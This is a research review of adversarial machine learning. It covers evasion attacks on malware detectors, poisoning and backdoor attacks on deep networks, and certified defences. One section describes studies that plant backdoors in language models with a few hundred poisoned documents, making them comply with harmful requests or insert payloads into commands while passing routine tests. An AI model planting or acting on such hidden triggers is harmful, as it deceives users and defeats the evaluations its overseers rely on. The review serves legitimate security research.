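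The embedding gives the network distances between bytes, and the attacker can compute a gradient with respect to it, but most points in the embedding space do not correspond to any byte. Suppose the embedding were a single number, with three available bytes at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. If the gradient at 0.1 indicates that a higher value would help, the attacker cannot take a small step to 0.15. The next available byte is at 0.4, where the gradient may have changed direction.

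The program also has to keep working, and changing a byte of its code will often break it. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), the attacker avoids this by adding bytes at the end of the file, where they are never executed, and uses the gradient to choose their values. A defender can strip these redundant bytes before classification. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) describes how the attack also fails if the file is already longer than 2 MB, because MalConv cuts off everything past that point.

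### From altered features to working apps

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gave a general account of these difficulties. Let z be a real app and φ(z) its features. An ordinary attack finds a change δ that makes φ(z) + δ look legitimate to the detector. The attacker then needs a working app z′ with those features, and usually has no direct way to find one. With images, the attacker can follow the gradient back through the network to the pixels. DREBIN's φ is a program that scans an app for properties, so it has no gradient and can't be inverted.

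Real changes also have side effects. Code that adds one useful feature may bring in other function calls, permissions or web addresses, so the result is

φ(z′) = φ(z) + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects. Suppose the attacker wants a feature with a weight of −1, but the code that contains it also adds features with weights of −0.4 and 0.9. The score falls by only 0.5. If the 0.9 were 1.6, the score would rise and the change would hurt the attacker.

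Pierazzi and colleagues argue that anyone designing an attack on real objects should specify four constraints:

- **Available transformations:** what the attacker can add, remove or modify.
- **Preserved semantics:** what the altered object must still do, and which tests check it.
- **Plausibility:** whether the object would look normal to a person who inspected it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the change survives ordinary clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs.

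Grosse and colleagues' attack meets the second constraint but is weak on the last, because a defender can detect and delete permissions that an app never uses.

To meet all four, Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from legitimate apps into malware. They collected pieces of code containing the features the SVM most associated with legitimate apps, and measured each piece's side effects in advance. For each malicious app, they chose the pieces that lowered its score most, until the SVM would classify the app as legitimate. They then inserted the code behind conditions that are always false but hard for an automatic analysis to recognise as false. The new code therefore changes the app's features but never runs.

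Researchers tested the attack on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They had full knowledge of the two target models, the ordinary DREBIN SVM and a hardened version. Every app that their tool modified without crashing evaded both models. The modified apps installed and started in an emulator, but this does not fully test whether they could still do harm. Most modifications took less than 100 seconds.

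The attacker had to add more features to evade the hardened SVM, but this made little difference to the apps' size and other statistics, since one piece of code can carry many features. The feature counts in the earlier experiments therefore overstated how much extra work the defence created for the attacker. The defence also reduced detection of unmodified malware more than it had in those experiments. Before the attack, the ordinary SVM caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (90%), while the hardened one caught 4,108 (69%).

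These targets were linear, but attacks that build working programs also succeed against deep networks. *Tarallo* (2025) attacks recurrent networks, which here process the sequence of system functions a program calls while running, one call at a time. This is difficult because the same program may make different calls each time it runs. When run again, the modified malware evaded detection in up to 99% of cases. It kept its original behaviour in 89%, so some of the malware that evaded detection may no longer have worked properly.

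### Attacks that need no gradients

Many Windows detectors use gradient-boosted decision trees, which add together many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Despite the name, they give an attacker no useful gradient to follow, like PDFrate's random forest. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) attacked such a detector without knowing its features, structure or scores. They could see only whether it labelled a file malicious.

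One attack used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agent tries to get a malicious file past the detector by applying a sequence of operations, chosen from a set meant to preserve the file's function. After many attempts, it learns which sequences tend to work and can apply them to malware it has not seen before.

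This attacker has so little information that it succeeds much less often than one with gradients or scores. In one experiment, it got 12% of ransomware past the detector. After Anderson and colleagues retrained the detector on evasive ransomware, a new attack succeeded 8% of the time. They warn that the operations did not always preserve the program's function in practice. Still, a 12% evasion rate could be enough for an attacker who can easily produce many variants and needs only one to get through.

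### Robust detection in 2025 and 2026

Some recent defences use the structure of malware instead of copying methods designed for images. The attack on DREBIN worked mainly by adding features with negative weights. A linear detector is called monotonic if it has no negative weights on features that an attacker can add, so adding such features can never lower its score.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) extends this idea beyond linear models. Write P ⪯ P′ if an attacker can turn program P into P′ with a given set of transformations. A detector f with threshold τ is robust if, whenever P ⪯ P′,

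f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

A detector is robust if none of the listed transformations can make malware it detects pass as legitimate. The paper proves that monotonic models can guarantee this, and that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one applied to suitable features. The guarantee doesn't cover other transformations. It can also make the detector less accurate, because the detector may have to ignore signs that a program is legitimate if an attacker could fake them. Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier monotonic detector for Windows had many false alarms and caught 13% less malware on average.

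Malware also changes over time, so some detectors adapt to new data every month. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests adversarial training on such a detector. The detector needed this training to resist projected gradient descent on its features. Against MalGuise, an attack that modifies program files, the training helped only marginally and severely reduced ordinary detection. Even without the training, the detector resisted MalGuise surprisingly well, perhaps because its adapted features dampened the effect of small local changes. The paper concludes that adversarial training designed for image attacks does not carry over to malware.

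### Whether real attackers use these methods

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson, Pierazzi and colleagues looked for evidence of such attacks outside research. Anderson had designed the reinforcement-learning attack. They found no case in the AI Incident Database that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A cybersecurity company then gave them data from a phishing detector that used deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing samples. Most were unlike its training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

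A 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector had similar results. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers often measure an attack's cost in queries, which ignores the human time a criminal would have to pay for.

Apruzzese and colleagues quote a related point from the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that attackers need few resources to compute an adversarial example but many to build a tool that can produce varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark. Pierazzi and colleagues' timings fit this, since searching for useful features took almost no time and most of the work went into modifying the code. But once they had built the tool, it could attack thousands of apps automatically. The economic argument is therefore strongest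 while each attacker has to build such a tool from scratch.

The evidence is also limited because the cases above concern phishing, not malware, and because a defender who finds an evasive file usually can't tell whether its creator used a gradient or guessed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that real attackers may compute gradients "but we cannot prove it (yet)". *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, also concludes that attacks on machine learning are less common than other security incidents. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues on this point for network intrusion detection, and argues that simple blind changes are more practical there.

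*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) argues instead that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques, and cites over 9,000 phishing sites that evaded a commercial detector. These are apparently the same samples that Apruzzese and colleagues describe as uncertain. Both papers agree that phishers rely on their knowledge of the field, so much of the disagreement is about what counts as an adversarial attack.

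A lack of gradients does not make a detector safe either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which studies a system used by Gmail, describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one at each step. Gradients mainly save the attacker time by showing which bytes to try.

### Whether deep detectors replaced older models

Deep learning took over image recognition much faster than malware detection. In 2018 Anderson and colleagues wrote that hand-designed features still seemed to give the best published results on malware, though they thought this might soon change. Two years later, *Adversarial EXEmples* described a set of 2,381 such features as the state of the art among traditional methods. The security company Endgame had released a version of MalConv and a boosted-tree detector trained on the same data, according to *Functionality-preserving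 Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020).

Researchers still work on both approaches. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces byte-reading detectors from MalConv to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (2025) compares deep networks with traditional models on Android. Security companies rarely publish their designs, so the share of products that rely mainly on deep learning is unknown.

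Facebook's spam detector, whose structure is public, has four layers that combine machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get through all of them. Apruzzese and colleagues report that deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Yet 78 of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 considered only deep learning.

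## Poisoning attacks on deep networks

Poisoning research continued after most attention had moved to adversarial examples, but researchers could not simply apply the 2012 attack on support vector machines to deep networks. The first attack to account for the training of every layer appeared in 2017, and it barely harmed its target. Later researchers often tried to cause one chosen error instead of lowering overall accuracy, and found this far easier.

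### Why the SVM derivation fails for networks

The 2012 attack calculated how a trained SVM would respond if the poisoned point moved slightly. The calculation has a general form. Let w be the model's parameters, J the training loss with the poisoned point x_c included, and L the loss on the attacker's validation set. If training ends exactly where the gradient of J is zero, then

dL/dx_c = −(∂²J/∂x_c∂w) (∂²J/∂w²)⁻¹ (∂L/∂w)

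The first factor is how strongly the moving point pulls on the parameters. The second is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives for every pair of parameters, which converts that pull into how far the parameters move. The last is how much their movement changes the validation loss.

A network's training has no unique optimum, and designers often stop it before it reaches any minimum, so the formula may not apply. The Hessian is also hard to store. For a small digit-recognising network with 450,000 parameters, it has about 200 billion entries and would take up roughly 800 gigabytes. An attacker can avoid storing it by using conjugate gradients, a method that needs only the product of the Hessian with one vector at a time. But the attacker still has to retrain the network to high precision each time the poisoned point moves.

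### Differentiating backwards through training

In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, avoided relying on the optimality conditions by treating the trained model as the result of T steps of gradient descent, whether or not those steps had reached a minimum. Each step is a smooth function of the previous parameters and the poisoned point, so the chain rule can carry a gradient back through all of them.

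Ordinarily this would mean storing the parameters from every step. Back-gradient optimisation, which other researchers had developed for tuning the settings of learning algorithms, recomputes them by running the training in reverse:

1. Train the model for T steps with the poisoned point included.
2. Compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the final parameters.
3. Undo the last training step. Add the poisoned point's influence on that step to a running total, and carry the gradient back to the earlier parameters.
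4. Repeat step 3 until all T steps are undone. The total is the gradient for the poisoned point.
5. Move the point in that direction and start again.

Suppose a model has one parameter w, which starts at 0, and the training loss is ½(w − x)², where x is the poisoned point. With a step size of ½ and x = 1, three steps take w to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The backward pass computes the derivative of w with respect to x by adding ½ from the last step, ¼ from the middle one and ⅛ from the first, which gives 0.875. Complete training would give a derivative of 1, so three steps already give a useful gradient.

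The published pseudocode reverses a step by adding back the gradient at the later parameters, but training used the gradient at the earlier ones. In the example, this would take w from 0.875 back to 0.8125 instead of 0.75. The error gets smaller as the step size gets smaller.

Muñoz-González and colleagues first tested the attack on small models, adding up to 20 poisoned points to 100 training examples from a spam data set. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for a network with one hidden layer of 10 units. Poisoned points made against one linear classifier worked about as well on the other, and somewhat less well on the network. Points made against the network did much less harm to the linear classifiers.

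The attack could also cause a particular kind of error, such as mistaking 8s for 3s. The attacker relabels the 8s in the validation set as 3s and minimises the loss on those labels. With 1,000 MNIST training images and less than 4% poison, this raised a linear classifier's error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

The test on a deep network was much less successful. The convolutional network, with 450,000 parameters, was trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisoned images raised its error slightly but not significantly, while ten images optimised against logistic regression raised that model's error from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient, but they called the experiment a proof of concept, and it tested only 1% poison in five random splits of the data.

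### How far poisoning can lower a network's accuracy

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested this kind of attack on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 data sets. Their own attack uses the general formula above, with conjugate gradients, but alternates 20 training steps for the target with one step for the attacker instead of waiting for training to finish. A separate network generates all the poisoned images together, rather than optimising them one by one, and each image keeps its original label. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the attacker adds poison equal to 3% of the training set.

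| Data and model | Accuracy without poison | Lost to back-gradient attack | Lost to the 2022 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | not run | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | not run | 5.54 |

The poisoning attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points, which more than doubled its error, from about 5% to 10.6%. But an adversarial example attack can reduce the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network to nearly zero. The poisoning attack took 162 hours to compute on ResNet-18, while the back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, on the small MNIST network.

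The size of the training set explains part of the contrast with earlier results. Lu and colleagues repeated the 2012 SVM attack and the back-gradient attack on the digits 1 and 7, keeping the poison at 3% while enlarging the training set. Both attacks became less effective.

The attacks might be weak because nobody has found the right poison, or because no such poison exists. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, approached this by choosing a bad model first and asking whether any poison could produce it. Training can stop at that model only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned data cancel:

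(1 − λ) g_clean + λ g_poison = 0

where λ is the poisoned share of all the data and each g is an average gradient at the chosen model.

In logistic regression, a poisoned point can only weakly pull the weights towards larger values, because its gradient fades once the model classifies it correctly by a wide margin. Its pull along the weight vector w never exceeds about 0.28. If the clean data pull the other way with a strength of 0.028, the attacker needs at least 10 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones to produce the target model, whatever those points look like. Above this threshold, a refined version of Koh and colleagues' KKT attack could often produce that model.

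The threshold applies to one chosen model at a time, and another bad model may have a lower one, so it does not prove that poisoning can never do much harm. The 2023 paper also shows that a network's parameters need not move far to make it much less accurate. When an attacker altered the MNIST convolutional network's parameters directly, a relative change of 0.5 lowered its accuracy by about 25 points. The 2022 poisoning attack moved the parameters farther, by 0.74, but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points.

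### Backdoors

An attacker who ruins a model's accuracy risks discovery, since the owner will probably test the model before using it. A backdoor attack avoids this by teaching the model to misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered users who download a network someone else has trained or pay a cloud service to train one. The attacker then controls the whole training process, and so has far more power than the 2012 attacker had.

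The method needs no bilevel optimisation. Gu and colleagues copied some MNIST training images, added a trigger (a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern) in the bottom right corner, and gave the copies new labels. In one version, they labelled each copy as the next digit up. The trained network gave the intended wrong label to more than 99% of test images containing the trigger, while its error on ordinary images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained on clean data. The attack succeeded even when images with the trigger made up only 10% of the training data, although Gu and colleagues do not say whether they measured the 99% figure at that rate.

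The network's first layer had learned filters that responded to the trigger. Ordinary test images do not contain the trigger, so testing on them cannot reveal the backdoor.

In another experiment, the trigger was a yellow square on a stop sign, and the network classified about 90% of the triggered signs as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs fell by less than a point. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network's last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network was correct on 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered ones.

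Gu and colleagues argue that backdoors would remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples. Adversarial examples exploit mistakes in a model trained without tampering, whereas a backdoored network correctly recognises a pattern and responds as it was trained to. A defence that makes a network more accurate on slightly altered images may not remove that response.

### Poisons with correct labels

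BadNets needs false labels in the training data and a trigger at test time, and often an attacker can arrange neither. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit that email, but can send other messages that end up in the training set. The focused attack on SpamBayes had a similar aim ten years earlier.

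Their attack on image networks starts with a target image t, which the attacker wants misclassified, and a base image b from the class the attacker wants it assigned to. Let f(x) be the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. The attacker finds the poisoned image

p = argmin ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term brings the image close to the target in the network's feature space. The second keeps it looking like the base image, and β sets the balance between them. If the base is a dog and the target a fish, the poisoned image still looks like a dog, so a person labels it "dog". When the network trains on it, the decision boundary moves to put the poisoned image on the dog side, and the target, which has nearly the same features, ends up on that side too. The poison is effectively an adversarial example that the attacker places in the training data.

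In the main experiment, the victim took a network already trained on ImageNet, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish. One of the 1,801 training images was poisoned. Shafahi and colleagues repeated this with 1,099 different targets, and the network misclassified every one. Its overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points. An earlier attack on the same task, based on the KKT approach, had succeeded 57% of the time.

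The attacker knew the frozen layers exactly. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. Because its features were fixed, the network also behaved much like the linear classifiers that researchers had poisoned before. Adding the poisoned image rotated the network's decision boundary by 23 degrees on average.

A single poisoned image failed when retraining could change every layer of the network. The network was a small CIFAR-10 model that started from trained weights. During retraining, its early layers adjusted so that the poisoned frog image no longer had the features of an aeroplane. The final layer's decision boundary hardly moved, and the network still classified the target correctly.

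To prevent this separation, Shafahi and colleagues blended a copy of the target into each base image at 30% opacity and used many different bases. An attack with fifty such poisons, about 0.1% of the training set, succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the bases were dogs. For aeroplane targets, it succeeded 53% of the time on random images and 70% of the time on those the network was least confident about.

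*MetaPoison* (2020) returned to bilevel optimisation, approximating the effect of retraining by looking only a few training steps ahead. It was the first attack to poison deep networks trained from random starting weights while keeping every label correct. Lu and colleagues later adapted it as a baseline, looking two steps ahead and averaging over 24 networks.

### How well the attacks survive a change of conditions

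These success rates depend heavily on the test conditions. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the original tests of four attacks that cause a chosen error, then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision, the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, succeeded 92% of the time in its original setting. Its success rate dropped to 51% when the victim used a more common training algorithm and randomly cropped and flipped the training images. With the same changes, the success rate of convex polytope, an attack that places several poisons around the target in feature space, fell from 88% to 19%.

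Feature collision also depended on the exact target image, and succeeded only 7% of the time when the victim network was shown a mirror image instead. A face or a car rarely looks identical in two photographs, so such an attack is of limited use against a system that relies on a camera.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then compared six attacks under the same rules. Poisons made up 1% of the training data and could differ from their base images by at most 8 levels per colour value. In the transfer tests, the victim trained only a new last layer on top of frozen features. The attacker either knew the network that computed those features or had to use a different one to make the poisons. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10.

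| Attack | Transfer, network known | Transfer, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33.0% | 7.0% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85.0% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26.0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10.0% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Witches' Brew chooses poisons whose training gradients resemble the gradient that would train the network to make the error the attacker wants. It was the most successful attack on networks trained from scratch on one of the benchmark's data sets, but Bullseye polytope did better on another, succeeding 44% of the time. The benchmark's low success rates for backdoor attacks don't apply to BadNets, because the benchmark required correct labels and nearly invisible changes to the training images.

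The same experiments show that the percentage of training data poisoned, the usual measure of an attacker's budget, is by itself a poor guide to an attack's difficulty. With that percentage fixed at 1%, success changed with the size of the training set, and in different ways for different attacks.

### Poisoning language models

The difference between the share of training examples that are poisoned and their number became more important with large language models. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training, uses enormous amounts of text from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million poisoned tokens.

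In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, fixed the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, which made eight configurations. They tested each configuration with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, inserted at random points in training, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

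Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to control about 0.27% of a common pretraining data set, which is well over a thousand times the share used for the largest model.

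The result seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that larger training sets were harder to poison. But they held the percentage of poisoned data fixed, and their attacker aimed to reduce performance on ordinary images. Every additional clean digit counteracts that attack. Ordinary documents are unlikely to contain the trigger phrase, so adding more clean text should do little to change the model's response to it. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

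Two further experiments suggest that the pattern extends beyond gibberish. First, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poison rates from 0.1% to 5% were similarly effective once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuned models, uses these results to explain why a small amount of poison can matter among far more clean data.

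Souly and colleagues state two main limits. First, they did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant, so they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Second, they tested only simple behaviours, and a more complex one might require more poison.

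*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addresses both points. It plants a backdoor that makes a model include the attacker's payload when asked to write computer commands, and follows the backdoor through three later stages of training: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The table gives average success rates for one of its two poison designs, which the paper calls declaration-based.

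| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 4.8% |
| 4 billion | 1.1% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 12.5% |

Later training did not remove the backdoor, and in the two larger models it worked far more often after fine-tuning than before. This may be because a model has to learn to follow instructions before it can reliably write the requested command, with or without a payload. The success rates were much lower than those for gibberish and varied widely, from 3.9% to 26.0% for the largest model after fine-tuning. Models trained without poison never produced the payload. After any of the later training stages, the poisoned models didn't produce it on ordinary prompts in the main evaluation either, so routine testing would probably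 miss the backdoor.

### Kernels as a tool for proving robustness

Some researchers have returned to the SVM to prove that poisoning cannot change a network's prediction. They use an SVM with the neural tangent kernel in place of a very wide network.

If f(x) is the network's output and θ its parameters, a training step on x moves θ along the gradient ∇f(x), where the gradient is with respect to θ. This changes the output on another input z in proportion to

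Q(x, z) = ∇f(x)·∇f(z)

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient is x itself, so Q is the ordinary inner product. In a network, Q usually changes during training. For example, the tiny network f(x) = abx, with parameters a and b, has the kernel (a² + b²)xz, which equals 2xz when both parameters are 1 and 8xz after training has doubled them. But if a layer has a very large number of units, each parameter needs to change only a little, and the kernel stays almost constant. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel is fixed, which makes the network equivalent to an SVM.

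Gosch and colleagues used this in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. Their attacker can change the features of some training examples by at most δ but cannot change labels. To certify the prediction for one test example, the method works as follows:

1. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each kernel entry could take under any permitted change.
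2. Replace the SVM's training with its KKT conditions. Each training example's weight α is zero, at its maximum C, or in between, and on-off variables encode these cases.
3. Replace each product of a weight and an uncertain kernel entry with a new variable that lies between the two extremes.
4. Search for the solution that pushes the test example's score farthest towards the other class.

If the score stays on the original side even under that solution, no permitted poisoning can change the prediction. If the score crosses over, poisoning may or may not be able to change it, because step 3 lets kernel entries vary independently in ways that no single set of poisoned examples could produce. Compared with actual attacks, the certificate was tight for small δ and looser for large δ.

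The experiments used graph neural networks, which classify each item partly from the items linked to it. One data set contained scientific papers linked by citations, with 10 labelled papers in each of two classes. The method could guarantee some predictions even when the attacker could slightly alter all 20 labelled papers. It guaranteed more predictions for networks that used the citations than for one that ignored them.

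The approach was practical only because there were few labels. With m labelled examples, the search has 2m on-off variables and (m + 1)² + 5m variables in total. For 20 examples, that is 40 on-off variables out of 541, but for the 60,000 MNIST training images it would be 120,000 out of about 3.6 billion. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, which adapted the approach to flipped labels, notes that certificates matter even at small scale, because a single flipped label can reduce one graph network's accuracy by over 17% on a small citation data set.

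For a network of finite width, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and Gosch and colleagues obtained all their results by training the equivalent SVM. A fixed kernel also means that the network's features do not change during training. In the experiments of Shafahi and colleagues, changes in the features defeated a single poisoned image, and their stronger attack succeeded by moving the target's features into the wrong class. The kernel theory therefore leaves out feature changes that can protect a deep network from poison or help the poison work.

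## Whether adversarial examples grew out of poisoning research

There is no sign that poisoning research led anyone to discover adversarial examples in image networks. The poisoning attack on SVMs came out about eighteen months before the paper that named adversarial examples, but poisoning research came first only if we compare those two papers. Researchers also never stopped studying poisoning, so the work on adversarial examples did not replace it.

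### Which came first

Evasion attacks on working systems are at least as old as poisoning attacks. Biggio and Roli count the disguised spam of 2004 as the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers and date the earliest poisoning attacks to between 2006 and 2010. They also mention an older, related attack in which fake fingerprints made from plastic-like materials fooled recognition systems.

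Szegedy recalled finding the effect in image networks in 2011, a year before the SVM poisoning paper. Goodfellow's earliest written record of this work is a 2012 email from the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. Goodfellow doesn't give the month, so we can't tell from the email whether the discovery came before the poisoning paper, but it does show that Szegedy's work was under way before the evasion attack on PDF detectors appeared in 2013. Goodfellow acknowledges that Biggio and colleagues published first.

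### The case for an older field

Biggio and Roli wrote "Wild Patterns" partly to correct a belief that adversarial machine learning began in 2014, when the paper by Szegedy and colleagues was published at a conference. They found this belief implied in a growing number of papers on security and computer vision. They cited early spam research as evidence against it, along with signs of an organised field: a 2007 workshop at the machine learning conference NIPS, a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, and a workshop on AI and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017.

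They accept that the two discoveries of 2013 were independent and had different aims, one to study security and the other to interpret networks. They add that Szegedy's group had expected the label to change only if the object or its background visibly changed.

Biggio and Roli also argue that deep learning researchers later rediscovered ideas that security researchers already had. The table lists their main examples and what the later work added.

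| Idea | Earlier work | Later work on deep networks | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate models | Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | The attacker generates most of the training inputs |
| Projected gradient steps | Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | Random starting points, and use at every step of training |
| High-confidence attacks | Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | A search for the smallest change that reaches a chosen confidence |
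| Retraining on simulated attacks | Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Application to networks, to improve ordinary accuracy |

The mathematics of defending against adversarial examples also had a precedent in work on SVMs. In 2009 Xu, Caramanis and Mannor studied linear SVMs trained to withstand the worst noise of a bounded size. A change of l2 length ε can lower the score y(w·x + b) by at most ε‖w‖₂, so guarding against it amounts to penalising large weights, much as an ordinary SVM does. If the change is instead limited to an l∞ length of ε, the penalty becomes ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived the same term for logistic regression five years later.

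Biggio and Roli are parties to this dispute, since both worked on the 2013 paper that supplies three of the four rows. But the dates are easy to check, and they support the claim of priority. They do not show whether the later researchers knew of the earlier work or relied on it. Projected gradient descent, for example, was a standard optimisation method long before either group used it.

### How far Goodfellow disagrees

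Goodfellow had credited the older work before "Wild Patterns" appeared. In *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), a guest lecture at Berkeley, he gave a timeline from Dalvi's spam attack through the 2013 evasion paper to Szegedy's. In 2018 he called the two discoveries of 2013 "concurrent work". Biggio and Roli thank him for comments on their timeline.

The two sides disagree about who first showed transfer. Goodfellow says that Szegedy and colleagues were the first to observe it, while Biggio and Roli claim the first experiment for their group, "at least in a gray-box setting". Both claims can be defended. Their group's PDF experiment came out first and showed transfer between two classifiers of the same type trained on different files. Szegedy and colleagues were the first of the two groups to show it between models of different designs.

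Some of the disagreement over priority comes from the definition. In the 2013 paper, an adversarial example was an image with a change too small to see. By 2018 Goodfellow preferred a broader definition: any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. His example was an apple he had photographed in a mesh bag to confuse an image tagger, which labelled it only "material". The broader definition also covers the disguised spam of 2004.

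Later writers have also blurred the history. Gourdeau's 2023 Oxford thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, says that Biggio and colleagues "independently observed" adversarial examples and that Szegedy and colleagues named them. It also credits the 2013 evasion paper with distinguishing poisoning from evasion, but Barreno and colleagues had drawn that distinction in 2006, and the evasion paper refers readers to their taxonomy.

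### Links between the papers

The two security papers are clearly linked. All three people who wrote the SVM poisoning paper also worked on the evasion paper, and the same Sardinian research project helped fund both. Both attacks compute a gradient, scale it to length 1, move a point a small fixed distance, and stop when the objective barely changes. Each paper also demonstrates its attack on MNIST digits, using a linear SVM with C = 1 trained on 100 images.

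Both attacks also use the same derivative of the kernel, but evasion is easier because the attacker doesn't have to predict how retraining will change the SVM. A group that had solved poisoning in 2012 would have had little trouble with evasion in 2013. The conclusion of *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* suggests that calculating how changes to an input affect a kernel classifier could help with evasion.

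In the evasion paper, Biggio and colleagues say that Golland's "discriminative directions" technique of 2002 inspired their gradient method. Golland had developed it to show what differences between two groups a kernel classifier had learned, so the evasion attack, like Szegedy's, drew partly on research into interpreting classifiers. Biggio and Roli add that they modelled the optimisation problem on their own earlier work on evading linear classifiers. The evasion paper's text cites the poisoning paper only once, near the end, for its way around the difficulty of finding a real input that matches a chosen point in feature space. The poisoning work probably gave the team useful practice, but the documented influences on the evasion attack are earlier research on evasion and interpretation.

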